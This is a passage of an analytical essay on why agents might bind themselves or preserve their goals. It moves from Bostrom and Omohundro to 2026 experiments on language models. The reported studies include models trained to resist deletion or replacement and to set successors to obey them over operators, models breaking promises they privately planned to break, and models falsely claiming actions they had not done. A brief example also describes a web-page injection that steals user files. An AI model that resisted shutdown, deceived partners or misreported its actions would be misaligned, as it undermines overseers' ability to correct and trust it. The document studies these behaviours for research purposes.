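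Now suppose the agent makes keeping its promises a final goal and gives it more weight than 30 paperclips. It will then do the work, so a supplier who can verify the change will deliver the steel, and the agent ends up 20 paperclips better off than with no deal. An agent that cares only about paperclips therefore has a reason to start caring about keeping promises too. Like the government in Kydland and Prescott's model, it needs to bind itself only because others can predict what it will do.

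The agent could instead leave a deposit worth 40 paperclips with a third party, who would pay it to the supplier if the agent skipped the work. That penalty would not change the agent's goals. Changing the goal is more useful when the two sides have no third party they both trust to hold the deposit.

Others may also care what an agent's goals are. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead. The captive should obey if doing so would lead to more paperclips than refusing. Bostrom's remaining exceptions are agents that have a final goal about their own goals, such as becoming compassionate, and agents that delete part of their goals to save memory because that part will almost certainly never matter.

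Bostrom was building on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who in his paper *The Basic AI Drives* imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters it to enjoy burning them. The agent would go to great lengths to prevent the change, since its later self would destroy what it now values. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is the transcript of a lecture he gave on the paper in March 2008.

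Omohundro also allows exceptions, and the one about memory is the same as Bostrom's. In his deliberately perverse example of a goal about one's own goals, an agent wants to spend as much time as possible having a goal that values nothing. It adopts that goal and then has no reason to do anything, including change back. His other exception concerns threats, while Bostrom's example concerns promises. An agent might acquire a desire for costly revenge and reveal it to deter a possible attacker. This is similar to what Elster describes people doing when they work themselves into anger to get their way.

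Bostrom gives the example of a person who decides to have a child. She may not like children, but she predicts that she will come to value her own child for its own sake. He suggests that she might want, as an end in itself, to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or she might want the experience of being a parent, which brings the new value with it. He also thinks people often let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Some apparent changes of goal may therefore be discoveries of goals they already had, which makes human cases hard to use as evidence either way.

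An agent may not need to change its goals to get the benefit of having different ones. Bostrom raises this in a footnote about evidential decision theory, under which an agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world. Such an agent might believe that many similar agents exist and will probably choose as it does, so if it adopts a concern for them, that is evidence that they have adopted one for it. But Bostrom notes that the agent could get the same result by acting, at every moment, as if it had that concern.

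Acting as if one had a goal is a resolution of the kind McClennen defends. It would satisfy the supplier only if the supplier believed the agent would still act that way after the steel arrived. A supplier who inspected the agent's goals would find only the goal of making paperclips, so to trust the agent, the supplier would also have to know how it makes decisions.

Even when no other agents are involved, an agent can sometimes achieve its goal better by letting that goal change. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right button, and pressing the right button changes its goal back. The agent should press the left button and accept the change, because otherwise it will never press that button.

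Gallow also asks what an agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. A perfectly rational agent would then be biased towards keeping its desires, as Bostrom expected, but not towards survival or acquiring resources. The bias is weak, since it means only that the agent is more likely to keep its desires than if it chose at random. Developers also don't pick desires at random, so we can infer little about any particular system from this result.

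*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a test for whether an agent has a reason to change its goals. Suppose the paperclip maximiser expects 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 120 if it becomes a promise-keeper. The test caps the value of the second future at 100, the value of keeping the goal. If the cap changes which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to tamper with its goal. The paper aims to construct goals that give an agent no reason to block changes its developers make, and it treats an agent's incentive to change its own goals as a separate danger.

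### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, attack Bostrom's argument itself. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that abandoning the goal is instrumentally irrational. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it fails to take the means to a goal it has.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, wakes up with no interest in the wall and does no more painting. She doesn't seem to have neglected a goal of hers on either day, since she worked towards it on the first and no longer had it on the second.

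The obvious reply is that Marian neglected her goal when she left the button alone. She still wanted a blue wall, and she knew it would never be blue unless she went on wanting it. If she had given away her only ladder that evening, she would have made a mistake at once, even though it wouldn't have affected the wall until the next day. Southan and colleagues accept this about ordinary means such as ladders. They think goals are different because Marian never fails at a goal while she has it.

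Whether they are right seems to depend on the kind of goal. The boy who finds girls repellent can let that feeling lapse without making a mistake, because he wants to avoid girls only for as long as he dislikes them. But a father who wants his daughter to be safe wants this even if he stops caring about her, so he has a reason to refuse a pill that would make him indifferent. The timing argument therefore works for goals like the boy's but not the father's.

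*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a related analysis of agents that can rewrite their own goals, and shows that the result depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose the paperclip maximiser could switch to a very easy goal and would then make no paperclips. The numbers in the table are invented.

| How the agent evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | What it does |
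|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 100 | 1,000 | Switches |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 100 | 100 | May switch by accident |
| By its present goal, foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 100 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

Only the agent in the last row reliably protects its goal. In Bernheim and colleagues' model of chosen preferences, it corresponds to a completely rigid person (λ = 1), and the agent in the first row corresponds to a completely flexible one (λ = 0). Most people presumably fall somewhere between, but an artificial agent need not. A developer who wants a system to finish long tasks has a reason to build one like the agent in the last row, since an agent that might lose interest overnight is not much use for a two-day painting job.

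The timing argument shows that rationality alone doesn't guarantee goal preservation, not that agents will abandon their goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap in the argument that agents will try to survive, because surviving may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole. Likewise, an assistant that wants to finish its work and wants its developers to be able to correct it might have little reason to resist a change to its goals.

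### The case for learning from people

These arguments start from what an ideal agent would do. In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that researchers should start from people instead, because people were the only known example of general intelligence acquiring values. Some people care about diamonds, though their genes could hardly contain a definition of a diamond. Some process must therefore turn simple rewards and experience into a concern for particular things. They expected the first human-level AI to acquire its values by a process more like this one than like anything in the idealised models.

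They wanted to use human evidence to explain how values form, and didn't recommend assuming that an AI will do whatever people do. On their view, we would learn very little about AI from the share of bank clients who accept a locked account, but could learn a lot from an explanation of how abstaining from meat turns into disgust at it. Unfortunately, most of the evidence on self-binding is like the bank figure.

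Genes may also contribute more than simple rewards. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled fifty years of twin studies and attributed about half of the variation in human traits to genetic differences. An AI that had all of a person's experiences might still acquire different values because it lacked the person's inherited dispositions, though this finding doesn't mean that genes specify particular values.

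Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a different reason to expect AI assistants to resemble people. A large language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to imitate the people and characters in that text. Its developers then train it on conversations between a user and an assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, this later training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many it can already imitate. On this view, it makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, much as one might ask what Hamlet wants.

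Some of their evidence comes from slips in which Claude models wrote as if they were human. One, asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

The way training generalises is stronger evidence. When researchers trained models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it, the models began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for the insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that the training changed the models' picture of the character they were playing, because a programmer who secretly adds security flaws is probably malicious, while one who adds them on request is only following instructions.

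They use the same reasoning to predict that if the Assistant dislikes answering harmful requests, it will probably also dislike the idea of being retrained to answer them. Bostrom would predict this too, but for a different reason. His argument covers any final goal, however trivial, whereas the persona model suggests that the Assistant will protect what a person in its position would care about losing. An assistant that resisted retraining of its ethics but not of its favourite typeface would fit the persona model better than Bostrom's argument, provided that its typeface preference was a final goal.

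Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The possibilities range from a language model that runs the character as an operating system would, with no goals of its own, to an alien creature that wears the character as a mask. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless dice problem and a request to help poison a city's water. When asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote that the coin landed on the side for the dice problem 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The model had shown no such preference before it was trained as an assistant. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote as the user.

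They also expect that much longer training on tasks could produce goals that don't belong to any human-like character. Programs that learned chess and Go from scratch pursue victory very effectively without imitating anyone, and evidence about humans has little bearing on such agents.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Bostrom warns against expecting machines to have human motives. He thinks human personalities form a small cluster among all possible minds, though they seem very different to us. An AI could have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach. He also objects to Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower sometimes resists. His example is filing a tax return, which nobody says people have a drive to do, although it helps them achieve many of their goals.

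Most human self-binding is a response to such tugs, so the objection is serious. It is strongest for agents that learn without human examples. A language model, however, learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and the persona model gives a reason to expect its assistant to end up near the small cluster of human minds that Bostrom describes.

Artificial agents may have no present bias. In standard reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the designer usually discounts rewards by the same factor for each step of delay. This is Strotz's harmony case, so the agent's preferences would not reverse and it would give up nothing to restrict its later options. A language model might still imitate the impatience described in its training text, so researchers need to measure its choices over time instead of assuming that it is patient.

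People also can't edit their desires directly, which is why Pascal recommended holy water and masses to those who wanted to believe. Software is easier to alter, but a language model's goals aren't written in its code. What it has learned is spread across billions of numerical parameters. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery, and can strengthen or weaken a trait by adjusting its pattern. This is more direct than anything available to Pascal, but far cruder than rewriting a goal. The developer normally has this power, because an assistant usually can't alter its own parameters.

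A more definite difference is that artificial agents can be copied. Coleridge had to hire a stranger with no stake in the outcome to keep him from opium. An artificial agent could leave a copy of itself to enforce a restriction while it faced the temptation. The copy would have the agent's original goals and wouldn't be exposed to the temptation, so it would be a better guard than any human helper, as long as the agent couldn't persuade it to lift the restriction.

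### From ropes to constitutions

How well human evidence carries over therefore depends on which human limitation a technique is meant to overcome. The table pairs each technique with its nearest artificial counterpart.

| Human technique | Artificial counterpart | Limitation it answers | Does the limitation carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ropes | Giving up a permission or deleting a password | A later desire that one can't control | Yes, if something may alter the agent's aims |
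| Penalties | A deposit with a third party | Temptation, or other people's distrust | Distrust does, but temptation may not |
| Habits | Further training | People can't edit their desires | Partly, because training is indirect too |
| Vows | A final goal of keeping promises | Others can't see one's intentions | Yes, unless others can inspect the agent |
| Personal rules | One policy for all later choices or all copies | Present bias and doubt about one's later conduct | The doubt may, even without the bias |
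| Constitutions | Rules that a group of agents adopts and enforces | Disagreement, and the lack of an outside enforcer | Disagreement does, but developers can enforce rules from outside |

An assistant that reads web pages has reason to restrict its own options even if it is perfectly patient. A page may contain hidden instructions meant to make the assistant send its user's files to an attacker. If the assistant gives up access to the files before opening the page, it can read the page without putting them at risk, even if the instructions change its aims. This is very close to Ulysses' situation, because the danger comes from what the agent hears or reads.

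Choosing a penalty that works requires predicting how strong the temptation will be, which many of John's clients in the Philippines got wrong. An artificial agent might do better by putting a copy of itself in the tempting situation and seeing how large a penalty holds it back. This would work only if the copy couldn't tell it was being tested. The agent would also have to care about losing what the penalty takes away, and an assistant may own nothing it minds losing.

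In Becker and Murphy's model, a habit weakens when a person stops practising it. A trained network doesn't change between training runs, so a disposition can last without upkeep or further reward, though later training on something else can overwrite it. The gym trials are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a trained disposition fades. But for developers, as in the trials, rewarding an act doesn't show whether the learner has come to value it.

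A monk who gives away everything he owns shows the abbot, who can't read his mind, that he is serious. If agents could inspect one another's goals, they wouldn't need such sacrifices, and Bostrom's promise-keeper would be easy to trust. But present methods can't fully verify a language model's goals, so its promises need the same support as human ones, such as a good record or something to lose.

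Personal rules would lose part of their purpose in an agent without present bias, because considering a series of choices together makes no difference to an agent that discounts at a constant rate. But a language model may have its own version of Ainslie's precedents. Marks and colleagues explain that once an assistant's reply begins by agreeing to a harmful request, the model infers that the character is going along with it and continues accordingly. An early lapse makes further lapses more likely, as it does for the drinker who takes her first drink as evidence about herself. Unlike the drinker, though, the assistant can usually start a new conversation with no record of the lapse.

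An agent that runs as many copies has another reason to follow rules. If a thousand copies face the same choice, each can expect that if it makes a small exception, the others will too. A person who tells herself "just this once" can hope to choose differently tomorrow, but a copy has much less reason to hope that the other copies will choose differently.

Evidence about human constitutions applies least directly to artificial agents. Weingast's account of mutual enforcement might apply to a group of agents that adopted common rules and punished members who broke them. But AI developers use the word "constitution" differently. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, describes the character and values that the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic wrote it and trains Claude to fit it, so one party is binding another, as Seip said happens in politics.

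In the version of Claude's constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI, even when Claude's own reasoning seems to favour doing so. The company's main reason is that people can't yet verify whether an AI's judgement deserves their trust. It also sets a few absolute limits for Claude to respect even when an argument for crossing them seems compelling, much as Holton advises people not to reopen a resolution. The appeal to trust makes Claude similar to Bostrom's promise-keeper, except that Bostrom's agent chooses its new goal to serve the goals it already had, while Anthropic chose Claude's goals.

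Marks and colleagues see the constitution partly as a way to create a kind of character that is rare in fiction, such as an AI that is comfortable with people modifying it or turning it off. That makes the constitution more like the upbringing Aristotle described than the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast. If Claude were one day free to rewrite the document and chose to keep it, the choice would be closer to self-binding. Even then, Claude would be choosing with values that Anthropic had shaped in training, much as Benedict's novice took his vow after a year in the monastery.

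## What experiments on language models show about binding and goal change

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a language model would choose to bind itself. Researchers could test this by offering a model 6 points now or 10 points later and letting it decide in advance whether to delete the 6. If the model took the 6 whenever it could, but gave up a point beforehand to have it deleted, it would be acting like a person who knows they have present bias. The researchers would also need to offer to delete the 10, because a model that accepted both offers might just be accepting whatever it is offered, like the gym-goers who signed up to exercise both more and less.

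Two papers come close to testing whether a language model would restrict its own options because it distrusts its later choices. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts Mischel's marshmallow experiments to language models and tracks their waiting minute by minute. This measures patience, not willingness to restrict one's own options. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents play a board game in which they pay chips to move and can negotiate contracts about their future moves. In one version, the contract transfers points from one player's final score to another's. These agents do bind their later conduct, but they do it to reassure a partner, as Bostrom's promise-keeper does, rather than to guard against their own later choices.

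### Telling a model what it is

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether a model's view of what it is affects what it protects. If a model is its weights, the numerical parameters set in training, deleting every copy of them destroys it, but if it is its goal, it loses nothing as long as another system pursues that goal.

Researchers trained five versions of each of five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on statements about what "I" refers to. For one version, "I" meant the model's weights. For the other four, it meant a single running process, a family of related models, a goal, or a set of stable preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short questions and answers, and a separate model checked that none expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

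Hao and Ho then told each model that it was checking records for a service and that someone had proposed ending one of these things, for example by replacing its weights and deleting the old ones. The replacement would do the job equally well, and the operator let the model decide. Hao and Ho report that each version rejected the loss of whatever it had learned to call "I" more often than the untrained models did, with increases ranging from 8 percentage points for the goal to 52 for the running process.

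The table shows how often each group rejected the proposal, averaged across the five models, so its figures differ from the paper's results for individual models.

| What the proposal would end | Untrained models | Versions that identify with it | Versions that identify with something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
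| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

The paper reports a 24-point increase for preferences, which is impossible if the untrained models already rejected the change 97% of the time. Its figures are close to the gaps between the last two columns, so they seem to compare each version with the other trained versions. Compared with the untrained models, rejection rose by 18 points for weights, 32 for the running process and 43 for the model family, but it did not rise for goals or preferences.

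One of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, also distorts the averages because before training it usually refused to answer and reached a decision about its goal in only 9 of 64 attempts. The other four models rejected a new goal 64% of the time before training and 79% of the time in the versions that identify with their goal.

The finding that training redirected resistance is better supported. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the trained versions were more likely than the untrained models to accept changes to things they did not identify with. For instance, the versions that identified with their model family rejected new weights only 5% of the time.

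The training changed what the models believed "I" means, so it may not have given them a new desire. They may already have been inclined to avoid their own end and applied that inclination to something else. If the persona selection model is right, they may instead have been working out how a character with that belief would answer. The closest human counterpart is a pledge that works by becoming part of someone's identity, although the models, unlike the teenagers who pledged abstinence, did not choose the change.

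The untrained models rejected proposed new goals and preferences more often than proposed new weights, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity. But the proposals offered no benefit, and a cautious assistant might turn down new preferences simply because they would make a working system harder to predict.

### Copies and successors

Hao and Ho next asked the models about copies. In one scenario, an exact copy of the model was already running elsewhere, and the model had to say whether that copy was itself. In others, it had to decide whether to let the copy or an unrelated system replace it, and whether to approve an extra copy that would bring no practical benefit.

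| What "I" refers to | Calls an exact copy itself | Accepts replacement by the copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system | Approves an extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

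The versions that identified with their weights mostly refused to have them deleted, but mostly agreed to be shut down if the same weights survived elsewhere. This fits Bostrom's view that a program loses little when someone deletes one of several copies. Human self-binding has no real parallel, since a person like Ulysses has no copy that would survive his death.

Approval rates for extra copies varied a lot between models. Untrained Gemma approved an extra copy of itself 69% of the time, while its trained versions did so at most 12% of the time. The other four models almost never approved one before training. The average rose despite the sharp fall in Gemma.

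Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. The untrained models nearly always had it take instructions from the operator (96%). Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences trained it to see itself as their continuation in 43% to 48% of responses, and had it put their instructions ahead of the operator's in 8% to 17%. The scenario left the decision to the model and gave no instruction against choosing continuation, though Hao and Ho describe that choice as going against the operator's instruction.

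When they could adjust the successor's training data, all the trained versions tended to favour material that taught their own view of what "I" means (67% to 88%). A parent who brings up a child in her own religion does something similar. But the models may have been favouring continuity in general rather than their own survival. When the versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences configured the successor of an unrelated system, they still kept that system's existing attribute in 61% to 100% of responses.

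All these results come from hypothetical multiple-choice questions. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so it is unknown how much the numbers would vary between training runs. They cite other evaluations in which some models did act to protect their current values from retraining.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A model that protects its goals should leave them unchanged when it can rewrite them. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, and tested it in conversations. It then either adopted the draft and repeated the process or declared that it had finished.

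Stroganov ran this 54 times. In a third of the runs, Stroganov told the model to create a better version of itself, in another third to make itself happier, and in the rest to do whatever it liked. Runs normally ended after 20 versions if the model had not stopped by then.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all runs, after about three versions on average. Grok-4 stopped in 67% of its runs, GPT-5.1 in 44%, Gemini-3 Pro in 22% and GPT-4o in 11%. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still had not stopped.

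A model may have stopped early for reasons other than guarding its values. The Claude models also rejected far more of their own drafts, with Opus rejecting 72% compared with 4% for GPT-4o. To test whether the adopted changes made any difference, Stroganov had every model except Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer available, compare answers produced under successive prompts without knowing which was which. In 20 comparisons, GPT-4o never reliably preferred either answer, so its repeated changes to the wording had no visible effect on what it did.

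The values in the prompts stayed much the same. For every model, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs, usually from the first version, and no model wrote a prompt that favoured deception or seeking power. The vocabulary was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty disappeared from the prompt at some point. One Sonnet run ended with an eight-word prompt: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

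This is weak evidence that models protect their goals, because the models could change only their prompts. Their weights, which shape a model's values before it reads any prompt, stayed the same, so their values were likely to stay much the same too. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each one's final prompts matched its own answers better than any other model's. The models are also dated, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the newest of the six in late 2025.

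Values did shift in a newer experiment with Claude Opus 5, reported in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026). The researchers gave coding agents a short statement of values and had them improve a program over 15 sessions. One statement favoured bold changes, for example, and another favoured proven methods. On a problem from a programming contest, the bold agents scored about 572,000 on average and the cautious ones about 512,000. When agents could revise their values as they went, those that started bold averaged about 557,000 and those that started cautious about 537,000. In a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

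The agents seem to have treated these values as advice on how to do the job. Bostrom expects agents to revise such means freely. But the bold agents did worse once they could edit them, so they did not reliably find better means. Each average comes from only ten runs on a single problem.

### Stored plans and earlier answers

An agent can also keep its plan outside the language model, much as a person writes a plan in a diary. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) built a game-playing agent in which ordinary software stored the plan and the language model used it to choose actions. The agent never departed from the stored plan (an abandonment score of 0). When Arjmandi removed the store, the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step (a score of 1).

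Much of this result comes from how it was measured. Without the store, the agent had no plan, so the software worked out what the plan would have been and checked the agent's moves against it without showing it to the agent. Departing from a hidden plan is closer to forgetting a plan than to being tempted away from it. The comparison also covered only one game, with three runs for each setup, and Arjmandi couldn't calculate a score for one of the runs without the store. The agent didn't complete a level in any of the project's 52 valid runs.

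Ainslie's account of personal rules depends on people treating their past conduct as a guide to what they will do next. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested whether a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. He inserted a "yes" or "no" into a conversation as if the model had said it, then asked a different question about the same subject. For example, the model might be shown as having said that chess is a sport, then be asked whether chess is physically demanding.

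Armstrong measured the effect as

log-odds of "yes" after a first "yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first "no".

Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models on 3,600 pairs of questions. If a model answers "yes" to the second question 73% of the time after a "yes" to the first and 50% of the time after a "no", the effect of the first answer is about 1. In every model, most of the effect depended on a single pattern of internal activity shared across topics. Removing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect.

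The first answer did not always pull the second in the same direction. In three models not yet trained to follow instructions, strengthening the pattern for "yes" pushed the next answer towards "no" for up to 21% of questions. In versions of the same models trained to follow instructions, this happened for 14% to 49% of questions. Ainslie's drinker refuses a drink because she foresees how it would affect her later choices, but nothing in this experiment required the models to look ahead.

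In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested whether telling a model to commit to a plan makes it more consistent. They had an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions that required it to look up facts, ten times each. Partway through, they told it to commit to a strategy, gave it neutral text of the same length, or added nothing. They measured how much the number of steps varied between attempts at the same question.

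The number of steps varied 28% less with the instruction to commit than with the neutral text, but it varied more with the neutral text than with no added text. Compared with no added text, the instruction reduced variation by only about 15%, which could be due to chance. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with neither, so there was no sign that committing made the agent more accurate. Verbeek's Ulysses has good reason to stick to his decision because he made it when he could think more clearly, but the agent had no such reason to trust its early strategy over what it might learn later.

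### Promises that models break or cannot keep

Models often fail to do what they publicly said they would do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had nine frontier models announce a move in simple games and then choose one privately. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without acknowledging that they were breaking a promise.

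Another experiment suggests that many of these promises were insincere from the start, not broken through weakness of will. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models write a private plan before each announcement, over ten rounds of six games. When a model broke its word, it had usually already written in its private plan that it would. This happened in more than 90% of cases in the settings with the most deception. Ulysses' crew, by contrast, kept their oath about the cattle until their food ran out.

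The same model could be honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another. Models also differed in whether they treated announcements as binding, so a promise can't reassure a partner unless both sides take it to mean the same thing. People who sign a written contract have usually agreed on what it means beforehand.

A model may also promise something it has no means of doing. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes can't keep a promise to remind them tomorrow. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent models 293 requests for things like reminders, callbacks and remembering a fact for next time. They counted a failure if the model made a promise it could not keep, claimed to have done something it had not done, or promised something it could do but did not use the required tool. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, so the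 failure rates may differ in ordinary use.

Four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%, but it also judged all the responses, including its own. It avoided failure mainly by declining or asking for more details, and even with the right tool, it sometimes made a promise without using it. The naive person in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model also wrongly expects to do things tomorrow, but she will have the chance to do them, while a language model may not be running then.

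Scheduling a reminder is a simple form of self-binding for a chatbot, because the scheduler will start the chatbot again at the right time. When the small models had no way to do what the user asked, telling them when they would run cut their failures nearly in half. It made no difference when they had a scheduler. Instructing them to use the right tool or say no removed most failures, but also made them refuse more requests they could have met. Checking each reply with a separate program and rewriting the ones it flagged removed more failures, with fewer needless refusals.
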